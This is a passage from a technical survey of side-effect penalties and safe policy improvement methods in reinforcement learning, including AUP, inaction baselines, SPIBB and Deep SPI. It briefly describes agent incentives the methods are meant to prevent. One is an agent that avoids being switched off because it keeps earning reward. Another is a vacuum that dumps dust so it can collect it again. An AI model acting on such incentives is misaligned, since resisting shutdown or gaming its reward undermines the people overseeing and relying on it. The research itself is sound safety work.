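When an agent is driving on a winding road, taking the no-op at almost any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that the agent then incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. Inaction rollouts do not help, since the car crashes both in the rollout from the current state and in the one from the baseline state. An agent can do more damage without a penalty when the baseline is worse.

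Penalizing all change, as AUP does, can also punish the agent for driving properly. If a single no-op would put the car in a ditch, steering round the bend preserves abilities that the no-op would have destroyed, and AUP counts that difference as impact.

The inaction baseline is not necessarily safer than the stepwise one. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans) gives the example of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the agent does nothing from that point on, the car will crash.

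One reply is to replace the no-op with a better default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this but admit that such a default is hard to define independently of the task. "Slow down and pull over" might suit a car, but it doesn't apply to an agent that controls a ventilator. Lindner and colleagues add that experts can sometimes write a safe policy by hand, though this takes time and is not always feasible. They think impact penalties won't be usable in tasks that need continuous control until somebody solves this problem.

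Researchers also disagree about whether the baseline has to be safe. Lindner and colleagues think it should be, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, say that it should only represent what happens by default. The agent does not cause any bad things that happen by default, and the baseline is meant to leave them out of the penalty. This makes sense for a robot that happens to be in the room when a shelf collapses, but less sense for an agent driving a car, which would crash by default only because the agent is in charge of it.

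Part of the trouble is that "doing nothing" can mean either leaving a deployed agent idle or never deploying it. If nobody had deployed a driving agent, a person would be driving, or the car would be in a garage. Marklund and colleagues separate the two meanings by adding to the MDP another set of transition probabilities for a world without the agent. People in that world keep improving their surroundings, so it is often a better standard than a world with an idle agent at the wheel. But an agent that used this standard in training would have to predict what people would have done without it.

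The reference can also be an ordinary alternative. One example in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares surgery for early-stage patients with less invasive options. This works where people already agree on a sensible alternative, but a general-purpose penalty cannot assume such agreement. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues assume that somebody supplies the baseline policy. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) accepts such assumptions, provided that researchers state openly which part of the problem they leave unsolved.

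### Offsetting that designers want

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo earlier actions, but sometimes an agent should undo them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house, so the agent should close the door behind it.

With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent has no reason to close the door. It incurs the penalty for a broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door does not remove the first penalty, and it takes an extra step. If the agent also incurs penalties for gains, closing the door adds a second penalty, since an intact vase now differs from the baseline. The inaction baseline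 handles this case correctly. In the world where the agent never left the house, the vase is intact, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues therefore went back to the inaction baseline, as part of a new way to define side effects. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase cannot put flowers in it. They give the agent a bonus for being able to carry out possible future tasks:

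bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E( γ^Nᵢ(s) )

Each future task i is to reach a particular state. F(i) is the probability of task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from the present state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the simplest version, every state is equally likely to be the next goal, so the designer does not have to list what to protect.

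On its own, this bonus leads the agent to interfere with a person eating sushi, because the agent can do nothing with sushi that has been eaten. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues illustrate how strong this incentive is with a world of two states, which moves irreversibly from the first to the second unless the agent prevents it. With γ = 0.99, the agent prevents the change unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be the next goal.

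To remove the incentive, they add an imaginary reference agent, which follows the baseline policy during the current task. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real agent earns its bonus only once both have reached the goal. If the agents need n and n′ steps, the bonus is proportional to γ^max(n, n′). With γ at 0.9 and a reference agent that needs 10 steps, this factor is 0.35 whether the real agent needs 5 steps or 10, but only 0.12 if it needs 20. If the person has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, no task that involves the sushi earns a bonus, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

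In a world without chance events, this removes the incentive to interfere, because the larger of n and n′ is never less than n′, so no policy can earn a larger total bonus than the baseline policy. In such a world, the bonus also creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds. The exact version interfered with the sushi once per episode without the reference agent and never with it. It caused no side effects in a grid with a vase on the shortest path, in the Box environment, or in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. An agent whose only bonus was for being able to return to the starting state moved both boxes in the puzzle into positions from which it could not recover them.

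The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A version that estimated the bonus with a neural network could handle the puzzle, but it still caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without a bonus. None of these grids tested whether the agent undoes the right things.

Returning to the inaction baseline restores the incentive to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues propose to solve this through the task reward, by rewarding every state in which the task is complete. They argue that designers can reasonably be expected to say what the task is meant to achieve, even though they cannot list everything an agent should leave alone.

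Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, states after the task is complete can have side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore those side effects. Second, many tasks have no point of completion because the agent earns its reward bit by bit. Third, an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

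One proposal is to distinguish between the means and the consequences of a task. Opening the door is a means of getting to the store, so the agent may undo it and its effects. An unbroken vase is a consequence of taking the vase off the belt, and often the reason for the task, so the agent should not undo it. If the designer has a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which, they can protect the states that follow from the goal state and let the agent undo anything else.

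This gives the right answer in both examples, but it needs a causal graph and a definite goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a definite goal state as an open problem. The rule also protects consequences that nobody wanted. If a robot delivers a parcel to the right place and the parcel blocks a fire exit, the blocked exit is a consequence of completing the task, so the robot would have to leave the parcel there.

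### Chaotic environments

Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline a world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The result matters a great deal, but they do not think it should count as high impact, because many other small events could also have swung the election.

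Their solution is to compare how likely various outcomes are, not which outcome occurs. Let X be the event that the AI receives its start signal, and let V be a list of values for coarse facts such as air pressures and stock prices. One of their penalties is

R = max over V of | P(V given X) − P(V given not X) |

Suppose the winner of the election is the only fact on the list, and Alice has a 50% chance with or without the AI. The penalty is then zero, even if the breakfast turns out to decide the election. If the AI rigs the election and raises Alice's chance to 99%, the penalty is 0.49.

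This formula works less well with a long list of facts. With billions of facts, every exact combination of values is extremely unlikely, so even the largest difference in probability could be tiny after the AI has rigged the election. Adding up the differences would avoid this. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as one example and say that softer versions could work. They rule out KL divergence because the AI's start signal is certain in one case and impossible in the other, which makes the divergence infinite.

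The list of facts cannot include the AI's own electricity consumption, which shows directly whether the AI is on, but it can include the consumption of the whole county. Armstrong and Levinstein would also keep the AI in a sealed box, so that people do not react to seeing it work. The facts have to constrain the AI before it becomes too powerful, because an AI that had taken over the world could set them to any values.

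Lindner and colleagues doubt that coarse facts are enough, because even a coarse fact such as the weather in a particular place is sensitive to small disturbances. If ordinary actions such as moving around have large and unpredictable effects, a penalty strong enough to prevent real damage also stops the agent from acting at all. The problem gets worse as the agent becomes better at predicting detailed consequences. Limiting its ability to predict would not solve this, because the agent needs foresight to avoid side effects.

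They suggest comparing how likely each state is under the agent's actions with how likely it is under the baseline actions, averaged over all disturbances that do not come from the agent. In 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that did this.

However, averaging over outcomes can miss interference. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who comes into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose the agent prevents all of these accidents but itself breaks the vase on one in nine of the other occasions. The vase still breaks 10% of the time, so a comparison of probabilities gives a penalty of zero. A comparison with what would have happened on each occasion would detect both the interference and the damage, but it fails in chaotic environments. A workable penalty would probably have to hold some events fixed, such as whether the person was going to hit the vase, and average over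 the rest.

*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) compares probabilities in more detail, although it does not propose a side-effect penalty. It subtracts the discounted distribution of future events under a reference from the distribution after a given action, so events that the action makes more likely get positive numbers and those it makes less likely get negative ones. Only the first action differs, and the agent then follows a fixed policy, which need not be inaction. This would avoid the problem with inaction rollouts, where an agent that jumps cannot prepare to land.

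### Choosing the penalty strength

Armstrong and Levinstein do not think it is safe to find the right strength by gradually weakening a strong penalty. The designer might lower the strength a million times without any effect and then, with the next step, go straight from an AI that does nothing to one that is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues likewise point out that, with any fixed step size, the designer can miss the useful range if it is narrower than the step.

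Sometimes no penalty strength works well. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste. One reaction produces 10 kilograms of toxic waste, and another, equally productive, produces 50 kilograms of oxygen. With a weak penalty the AI chooses the toxic reaction, and with a strong one it shuts down the plant. No strength makes it choose the oxygen reaction, because the penalty depends only on the mass of the waste, not on whether it is harmful.

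Armstrong and Levinstein give a more general reason. If people notice that a powerful AI has done anything at all, the news might affect economic policy and the future development of AI. Any action could then have a large impact, and there might be no penalty strength at which the AI is both useful and safe.

One solution is to exempt the effect that people want from the low-impact requirement. In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs calculate where to aim a laser, one giving the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each AI must have a low impact under the assumption that the other is switched off. Under that assumption the laser would miss, so giving the correct coordinate would have little impact. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits. The method fails if the AIs can observe each other, because each would then have to act on an assumption it can see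 is false. Other exemptions are less safe. For example, if the designers exempt everything in an AI's messages, the messages can still be dangerous.

### AUP in SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley created the game SafeLife as a benchmark for work on side effects. They wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli worked on applying AUP to such environments.

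SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come to life or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent can move, create a living cell, destroy one or do nothing. No cell comes to life or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it. The game has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds.

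The agents had to build gray cells in marked places or remove red ones. Green patterns did not affect the task reward and were used to measure side effects. The side-effect score was the distance between the green cells at the end of the episode and the green cells as they would have been if the game had run without the agent's interference, so the score also relied on a form of inaction baseline.

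The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. They used this number as the only auxiliary reward, instead of random rewards for individual states, which would have taken far too long to learn in such a large game. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain, then 3.9 million steps learning the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent also learned with PPO, but without a penalty.

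| Task | Side effects with AUP, relative to PPO | Reward with AUP, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build gray cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Another agent incurred a penalty for any difference from the starting state. It disturbed fewer green cells than AUP in two of the three tasks where no cells appeared at random, although it earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. This fits the argument that the starting state is a poor baseline in a world that changes on its own.

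Turner and colleagues averaged most results over four sets of eight levels, with about five runs per set. They tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. In a separate experiment with a new level in every episode, some settings still reduced side effects considerably without lowering the reward.

The penalty again worked only up to a certain strength. The agent became more cautious with a final λ of 0.5 but stopped moving at higher values. The researchers raised λ gradually because an agent that faces a large penalty too early settles on doing nothing before it can learn a better policy. *RLVP* (2026) calls a similar result the "inaction trap": agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, did not complete the task in any run.

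A single auxiliary reward worked well, but four or eight worked worse, even though adding more had reduced side effects in the small gridworlds. This difference remains unexplained. Turner and colleagues also noted that some environments lack a no-op action and that AUP might miss effects far from the agent.

### Inaction baselines in 2025 and 2026

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that impact measures are limited to fairly simple environments because they require an agent to observe the state of the world. Osogami would instead compare sequences of actions, with a record of past behavior rather than inaction as the standard. If experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions is very low risk, regulators could let an agent take T actions in a row without supervision.

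*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that have only beliefs about the state. The agent's utility has five components: deference to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The weights are so far apart that no gain on the task can outweigh the limits on impact, which removes the usual trade-off between the two. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents and adjusts its strength from observed losses.

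*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of AI agents, also uses a no-op as its baseline. Under its definition, an action has a side effect if, compared with the no-op, it changes the likely state of something listed in a contract, such as a database or a financial ledger, and the agent cannot easily reverse the change by itself. The contract fixes the no-op in advance because an operator who could choose it after seeing the price would pick the one that made the agent's action look least harmful.

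Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, measured how an agent with an inaction baseline behaves when somebody needs help. Their gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal and penalized when its actions reduce auxiliary rewards compared with doing nothing (the no-op). In one grid, the vat with the trapped person stands on the shortest route. Without the penalty, the agent smashed the vat to get past and so rescued the person 98.7% of the time. With the penalty, it left the vat intact and rescued the person 0.3% of the time.

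The penalty worked as designed, since smashing a vat is irreversible and the person would have stayed trapped if the agent had done nothing. Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the trapped person's situation. The agent estimates this improvement by applying its own auxiliary values to the person's position. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and in a similar grid with nobody trapped, the agent still left 99.2% of the vats intact. The added reward is also measured against the no-op, but it includes the other person's gains as well as losses.

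## Safe policy improvement: doing no worse than the existing policy

If a working system is already in service, designers can compare a new agent with that system instead of with doing nothing. Safe policy improvement (SPI) uses the existing system's policy as the reference and requires that a replacement learned from a fixed dataset be very unlikely to perform much worse.

### The guarantee

With the environment made explicit, the condition on the new policy π is

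ρ(π, M\*) ≥ ρ(π₀, M\*) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ

where π₀ is the existing policy, M\* is the true environment, and ρ(π, M) is the return of π in environment M. The return here is the plain discounted total, without the factor 1 − γ used earlier. As before, ζ is the largest acceptable loss and δ the largest acceptable probability of a greater one.

An algorithm could meet this condition by returning the old policy every time. Laroche and colleagues therefore start from the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected return among those that meet the condition. Nobody can solve this problem exactly except in very small cases, so every practical method simplifies it.

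The guarantee applies to performance as measured by the designer's reward, so it does not protect against a wrong reward. The robot vacuum that empties its bin onto the carpet to collect the dust again would meet the guarantee, because it gets a higher return than a program that cleans without dumping dust.

The return is also an average, so a new treatment policy can pass while harming a small group of patients if the other patients gain enough. Seldonian algorithms, the subject of the next section, let the designer limit such harms separately.

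### High-confidence policy improvement

One approach is to test the new policy on old data before using it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum return and a probability δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy whose return is below the minimum is at most δ. If the user sets the minimum to the old policy's return, this is safe policy improvement with ζ = 0.

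The data show how well the old policy did, not how well the new one would do. Importance sampling estimates the new policy's return by giving each recorded trajectory (the states, actions and rewards of one episode) a weight:

w = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ)

The product runs over all the steps of the trajectory. A trajectory counts for more if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce it. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return, as long as the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one takes. The method does not need a model of the environment, so it works even with infinitely many states.

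The weights can vary enormously. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the ten actions in a recorded trajectory, that trajectory's weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and it can dominate the average. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task.

To allow for this noise, the algorithm uses a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate. Laroche and colleagues' implementation trains a new policy on one part of the data and mixes it with the old policy in eleven proportions, from entirely new to entirely old. It then computes a lower bound on each mixture's return from the rest of the data and keeps the mixture with the highest bound.

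There are three ways to compute the bound. A concentration inequality makes few assumptions but is very cautious. Student's t-test is less cautious but assumes that the average return is normally distributed. Bootstrap resampling estimates the distribution by drawing repeatedly from the data, which takes a lot of computing time. Laroche and colleagues chose the t-test.

*Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) shows how conservative bounds from concentration inequalities can be. In one comparison, the importance-sampling lower bound stayed just below zero at every sample size, while the paper's own bound rose from −0.13 to 0.85 as the data increased. According to the paper, importance sampling can require about 10 million trajectories to give a tight bound.

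Thomas and colleagues also proposed running their algorithm repeatedly to keep improving the policy. They originally put the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, when it no longer guarantees anything. Thomas notes that the bound may not be tight, so the true probability may be lower.

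### Robust baseline regret

Another approach is to list the environments that are consistent with the data and compare the two policies in each of them. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, assume that the learner has an inaccurate model of the environment and knows how inaccurate it might be. If Ξ is the set of environments within this margin of error, the learner looks for the policy π that maximizes

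min over M in Ξ of ( ρ(π, M) − ρ(π₀, M) )

This is the smallest improvement over the old policy in any plausible environment. Comparing both policies in the same environment can change whether the learner accepts the new one. Suppose there are two plausible environments. The old policy earns 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and the new one earns 0.6 and 0.3. The new policy is better by 0.1 in both, but a learner that compared its worst result, 0.3, with the old policy's best, 0.5, would reject it.

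The method can change the policy where the model is accurate and fall back on the old policy elsewhere. But Petrik and colleagues proved that the optimization problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They proposed an approximate algorithm and reported that it significantly outperformed standard methods in several test environments.

Laroche and colleagues left this algorithm out of their experiments for three reasons. It assumes that the model makes no errors about the actions the old policy takes, which amounts to assuming a perfect model if the old policy has some chance of taking any action. The algorithm is also slow, so its safety is hard to test except on simple tasks. Finally, it needs a safety test to keep its guarantee, and that test failed every time they tried it.

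### SPIBB step by step

The algorithm of Laroche and colleagues, SPI with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), avoids the hard optimization problem by deciding in advance where the policy may change. "Bootstrapping" here means relying on the old policy, not statistical resampling. The algorithm needs the dataset and the old policy's action probabilities, and works as follows:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state of the dataset.
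2. Build an estimated environment M̂ from the average rewards and the frequencies of the next states.
3. Mark every state-action pair that occurs fewer than N∧ times as uncertain. The user chooses the threshold N∧.
4. Copy the old policy's probability for every uncertain pair.
5. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated return.
6. Estimate the returns again under the new policy, and repeat step 5 until the policy stops changing.

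Laroche and colleagues give an example with four actions in one state. They describe a relaxed version of SPIBB that is allowed to lower the probability of an uncertain action but not to raise it.

| Action | Estimated return | Enough data? | Old policy | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
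| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An ordinary learner would always choose action 4, which has the highest estimate. SPIBB keeps that action's probability at 0.2 because the estimate is based on too little data. It gives the combined 0.7 probability of actions 2 and 3 to action 3. SPIBB also has to keep taking action 1, which looks bad, because its estimate is equally unreliable.

SPIBB doesn't limit how far the new policy can move from the old one where there is enough data. If the old policy took an action 2% of the time in some state, the new policy can take it every time, provided that action and all the alternatives occur often enough in that state in the dataset. Behavior regularization, by contrast, usually penalizes distance from the old policy.

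### The safety theorem

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's new policy π performs no worse than the old one up to a margin of

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − ( ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π₀, M̂) )

The first part is the possible error in the comparison:

- **V_max** is the largest possible size of a return. If returns can be ten times as large, so can the error.
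- **1/(1 − γ)** is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter, 20 when γ = 0.95. Small errors in the model add up over these steps.
- **N∧** is in the denominator under a square root, so halving the error takes four times as many visits.
- **The logarithm** allows for the fact that the estimates for all state-action pairs must be accurate at once. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A smaller δ increases the logarithm only slowly.

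The second part is the improvement in the estimated environment, which reduces the margin. If this improvement exceeds the possible error, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

The theorem holds even when the dataset contains hardly any examples of some actions. The proof assumes that the old policy collected the data, and it groups each well-sampled action with any uncertain actions that follow it. The new policy takes those uncertain actions exactly as often as the old one did, so the dataset shows what usually happens over the whole sequence, even if it contains too little about each uncertain action to judge it separately.

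The relaxed version has no such guarantee, because it can drop uncertain actions. An action may look bad after one unlucky outcome even though the old policy depended on it.

The probability δ also means something different than in high-confidence policy improvement. Thomas and colleagues use δ to limit how often their algorithm would fail across the datasets it might have received. Laroche and colleagues describe their bound as Bayesian, meaning that it takes the dataset as fixed and covers the environments that are plausible given that data.

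### How much data the theory requires

If the dataset covers every state-action pair well enough, the learner can ignore the old policy and choose the best policy in the estimated environment. Laroche and colleagues use a result from Petrik and colleagues to calculate how many visits to each pair this takes:

N∧ = ( 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) · ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ )

In a small gridworld with 25 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, setting ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 makes the first factor 320,000 and the logarithm about 25.6, so the formula requires about 8.2 million visits to each state-action pair. With 100 pairs, the dataset would need at least 820 million steps. The error term in the SPIBB theorem has a larger constant, so reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million visits to each uncertain pair's well-sampled alternatives.

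Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 10 in their experiments. With N∧ = 10, the theorem gives an error term of about 181 for the same gridworld. Returns in this gridworld lie between 0 and 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. The experiments show that the algorithm often works with little data, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

Later work has improved the formula. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) quotes a bound in which the logarithm contains the squares of the numbers of states and actions instead of 2^|S|, so the requirement grows much more slowly as the environment gets larger. Even so, the paper notes that researchers usually choose N∧ by hand and calculate the resulting ζ afterwards.

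### Laroche and colleagues' experiments

The first test used a 5 × 5 gridworld in which the agent moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. The old policy had a return of 0.4, and the best possible return was 0.6.

The researchers repeated the procedure 100,000 times. Each time, they generated new datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, trained a policy with each method and measured its true return. They reported the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. The second figure is more relevant to safety, because a method can do well on average and still occasionally produce a terrible policy.

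| Method | Average of all runs | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning from the estimated environment | Better than the old policy, but far from the best | Poor, sometimes even with very large datasets |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Cautious with little data, still far from the best with more | Nearly safe |
| Robust MDP (best worst-case return) | Worse than ordinary learning | Too low to appear on the graph |
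| Reward-adjusted MDP (penalty for rare actions) | Among the best | Worse than the old policy with small datasets |
| SPIBB | Close to the best | Safe, except with a low threshold and only 10 trajectories |
| SPIBB, relaxed version | Among the best | Safe |

Ordinary learning did badly because the old policy took some actions very rarely. Even a large dataset might contain only one or two examples of such an action, and if these happened to turn out well, the learner built its policy around that action.

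The robust method had the opposite problem. It maximized the return in the worst plausible environment, so the agent ignored the goal and stayed in the middle of the grid, where there was the most data. The full method includes a safety test and falls back on the old policy if the test fails. The test failed with every dataset of fewer than 50,000 trajectories, so the researchers reported results without it.

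The competing methods also used settings far from the theoretical ones. The reward-adjusted method subtracts κ/√N from the reward for an action that occurs N times in the data. In theory, κ should be about 100, but the method worked only when κ was about 0.003. At 0.004 the agent avoided the goal, and at 0.002 the penalty had almost no effect. High-confidence policy improvement did best with δ = 0.9, which is a confidence level of only 10%.

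In another test, a random policy collected the data, which breaks an assumption of the SPIBB theorem. Both versions of SPIBB still did better than the competing algorithms, but they were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and datasets of 20 trajectories or fewer.

The researchers also generated random environments with 50 states and varied the quality of the old policy. When the old policy was poor, ordinary learning and the reward-adjusted method did best, even in the worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets. When the old policy was close to the best possible, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. So staying with the old policy where data are scarce is most useful when that policy is good.

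To test SPIBB on a larger problem, the researchers combined it with DQN, which estimates returns with a neural network. The task was to fly a simulated helicopter to a target. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the same state almost never occurs twice and the algorithm cannot count visits. Instead, it estimated a count for each state and action by adding up how similar the state was to each state in the dataset where that action was taken.

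Over 300 runs with each setting, ordinary DQN produced policies that were significantly worse on average than the old policy, and its worst 10% of runs received the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN improved the average with a threshold of 1 or more, and also the worst 10% with a threshold of 8 or more. The similarity measure suits a task where nearby positions call for similar actions, but the safety theorem does not cover this measure.

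### Soft-SPIBB

SPIBB treats an action with nine examples completely differently from one with ten if the threshold is 10. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with an error budget ε for each state s:

Σ e(s, a) · | π(a|s) − π₀(a|s) | ≤ ε

The sum runs over the actions a, and e(s, a) is the possible estimation error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. Suppose the budget is 0.06. If two actions each have an error of 0.1, the algorithm can move a probability of up to 0.3 from one to the other. If one of them has an error of 0.5 instead, it can move only 0.1.

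Nadjahi and colleagues give two guarantees. The first limits the loss to at most εV_max/(1 − γ) if, in every state, the new policy's actions have at least as high an estimated return as the old policy's, assuming that the agent follows the old policy afterwards. The algorithms meet this condition if they stop after one round of improvement. In the gridworld above, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires a budget ε of 0.005. Even with 1,000 examples of each of two actions, the algorithm could then move only about 2% of the probability between them.

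The other guarantee allows more rounds, but it assumes that the estimation error does not grow too quickly from one state to the next. Nobody can check this directly without knowing the true environment. The bound also grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), while SPIBB's grows linearly. Still, Nadjahi and colleagues report that Soft-SPIBB had better average and worst-case results than SPIBB in their experiments.

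### Lower data needs from known structure

Engelen and colleagues reduce the amount of data SPIBB needs by using what the designer already knows. On a frozen lake, for example, the designer may know that the probability of slipping is the same on every square without knowing what that probability is. The algorithm can then combine the examples from all squares, so fewer state-action pairs fall below the threshold.

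They also remove actions that cannot be part of the best policy. If the best possible outcome of an action is worse than what the agent can guarantee by acting differently, the algorithm can discard that action without any data. A more precise version of this test proved impractical. One program took six hours to establish that it could not discard a single state-action pair, and another had not finished after twelve hours.

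The researchers tested the practical methods in five environments, with 1,024 runs in each and a threshold of 200. Combining examples cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in a gridworld and in rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Discarding actions cut it by a factor of about 100 in two other environments.

In three environments, some of the worst runs performed worse than the old policy, and the drop was larger than with ordinary SPIBB. When many state-action pairs share an estimate, an error in that estimate affects all of them. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduced the problem in rock-paper-scissors. Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss was within the permitted margin ζ, but the margins were very wide, at about 41 for 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and about 2,895 in a taxi simulation.

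### Deep SPI

The original SPIBB needs a list of states and a count for each action, which rules out tasks where the agent sees images. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends safe policy improvement to such tasks and, unlike the other methods here, lets the agent keep collecting data as it learns. The reference is the agent's current policy, so it changes after every update.

The agent learns a world model, a simplified simulation of its environment. The model may be badly wrong about situations the current policy rarely reaches, and a large change of policy could take the agent straight into them. Delgrange and colleagues therefore limit the ratio between the new and the current probability of each action:

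2 − C ≤ π_new(a|s) / π_current(a|s) ≤ C

With C = 1.2, the probability of an action that the agent now takes 10% of the time must stay between 8% and 12%. The researchers proved that the real improvement is at least the improvement in the world model minus an error ζ. This error depends on the world model's average accuracy on data from the current policy, the length of the episodes and the size of the policy change. The theorem requires C to be below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, this limit is about 1.05, so an action's probability could rise from 10% to at most about 10.5% in one update.

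Like PPO, the practical algorithm removes the incentive to exceed the limit but does not enforce it. It also includes the world model's errors in the same objective. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, it did as well as or better than PPO and another method that learns a world model.

A small maze illustrates one of the errors Deep SPI addresses. The agent usually enters an upper corridor and occasionally a lower one. At the end, moving up earns a large reward in the upper corridor but a very large penalty in the lower one. PPO's neural network learned to represent the two ends as the same state, so the agent always took the safe option and earned a return of about 4.8. With Deep SPI, the network distinguished the two ends, and the agent earned about 8.

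### Protecting against an unsafe old policy

SPIBB falls back on the old policy when data are scarce, even if the old policy is dangerous. Galesloot and colleagues address this with a shield, a filter that removes unsafe actions before the algorithm chooses among the rest. The designer has to specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible.

The method uses the data to calculate a range for the probability of each transition. It then calculates the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities in these ranges. If an action's risk of failure is above a chosen limit, the shield removes it from both the old policy and the new one. SPIBB then improves on the corrected old policy.

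Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in each of four environments. The shield helped most with small datasets. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one at every dataset size. When data was scarce in a frozen-lake gridworld, the shielded agents did not reach the goal but almost always avoided the holes.

The risk limit applies only from the current state onwards, so it doesn't count risks the agent has already taken. With a limit of 20%, the shield could allow an action with a 10% chance of disaster if a safe route exists afterwards. An agent that took five such actions in a row would have a 41% chance of disaster. When no action meets the limit, the method allows the actions that come closest.

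In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) study single decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, and use a different test for when to fall back. Their algorithm finds a set of policies that perform almost as well on the data as the best one. Where these policies disagree about a patient, it can abstain and leave the decision to an expert or an existing policy. Counting matching examples would not work well here because two patients rarely have exactly the same characteristics.

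### Best-of-N sampling from a language model

The same idea can limit how strongly a company optimizes a language model's answers. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring program selects the one it scores highest. With N = 1, this is the original model. As N grows, the scores rise, but the quality of the selected responses can eventually fall because the scoring program is imperfect.

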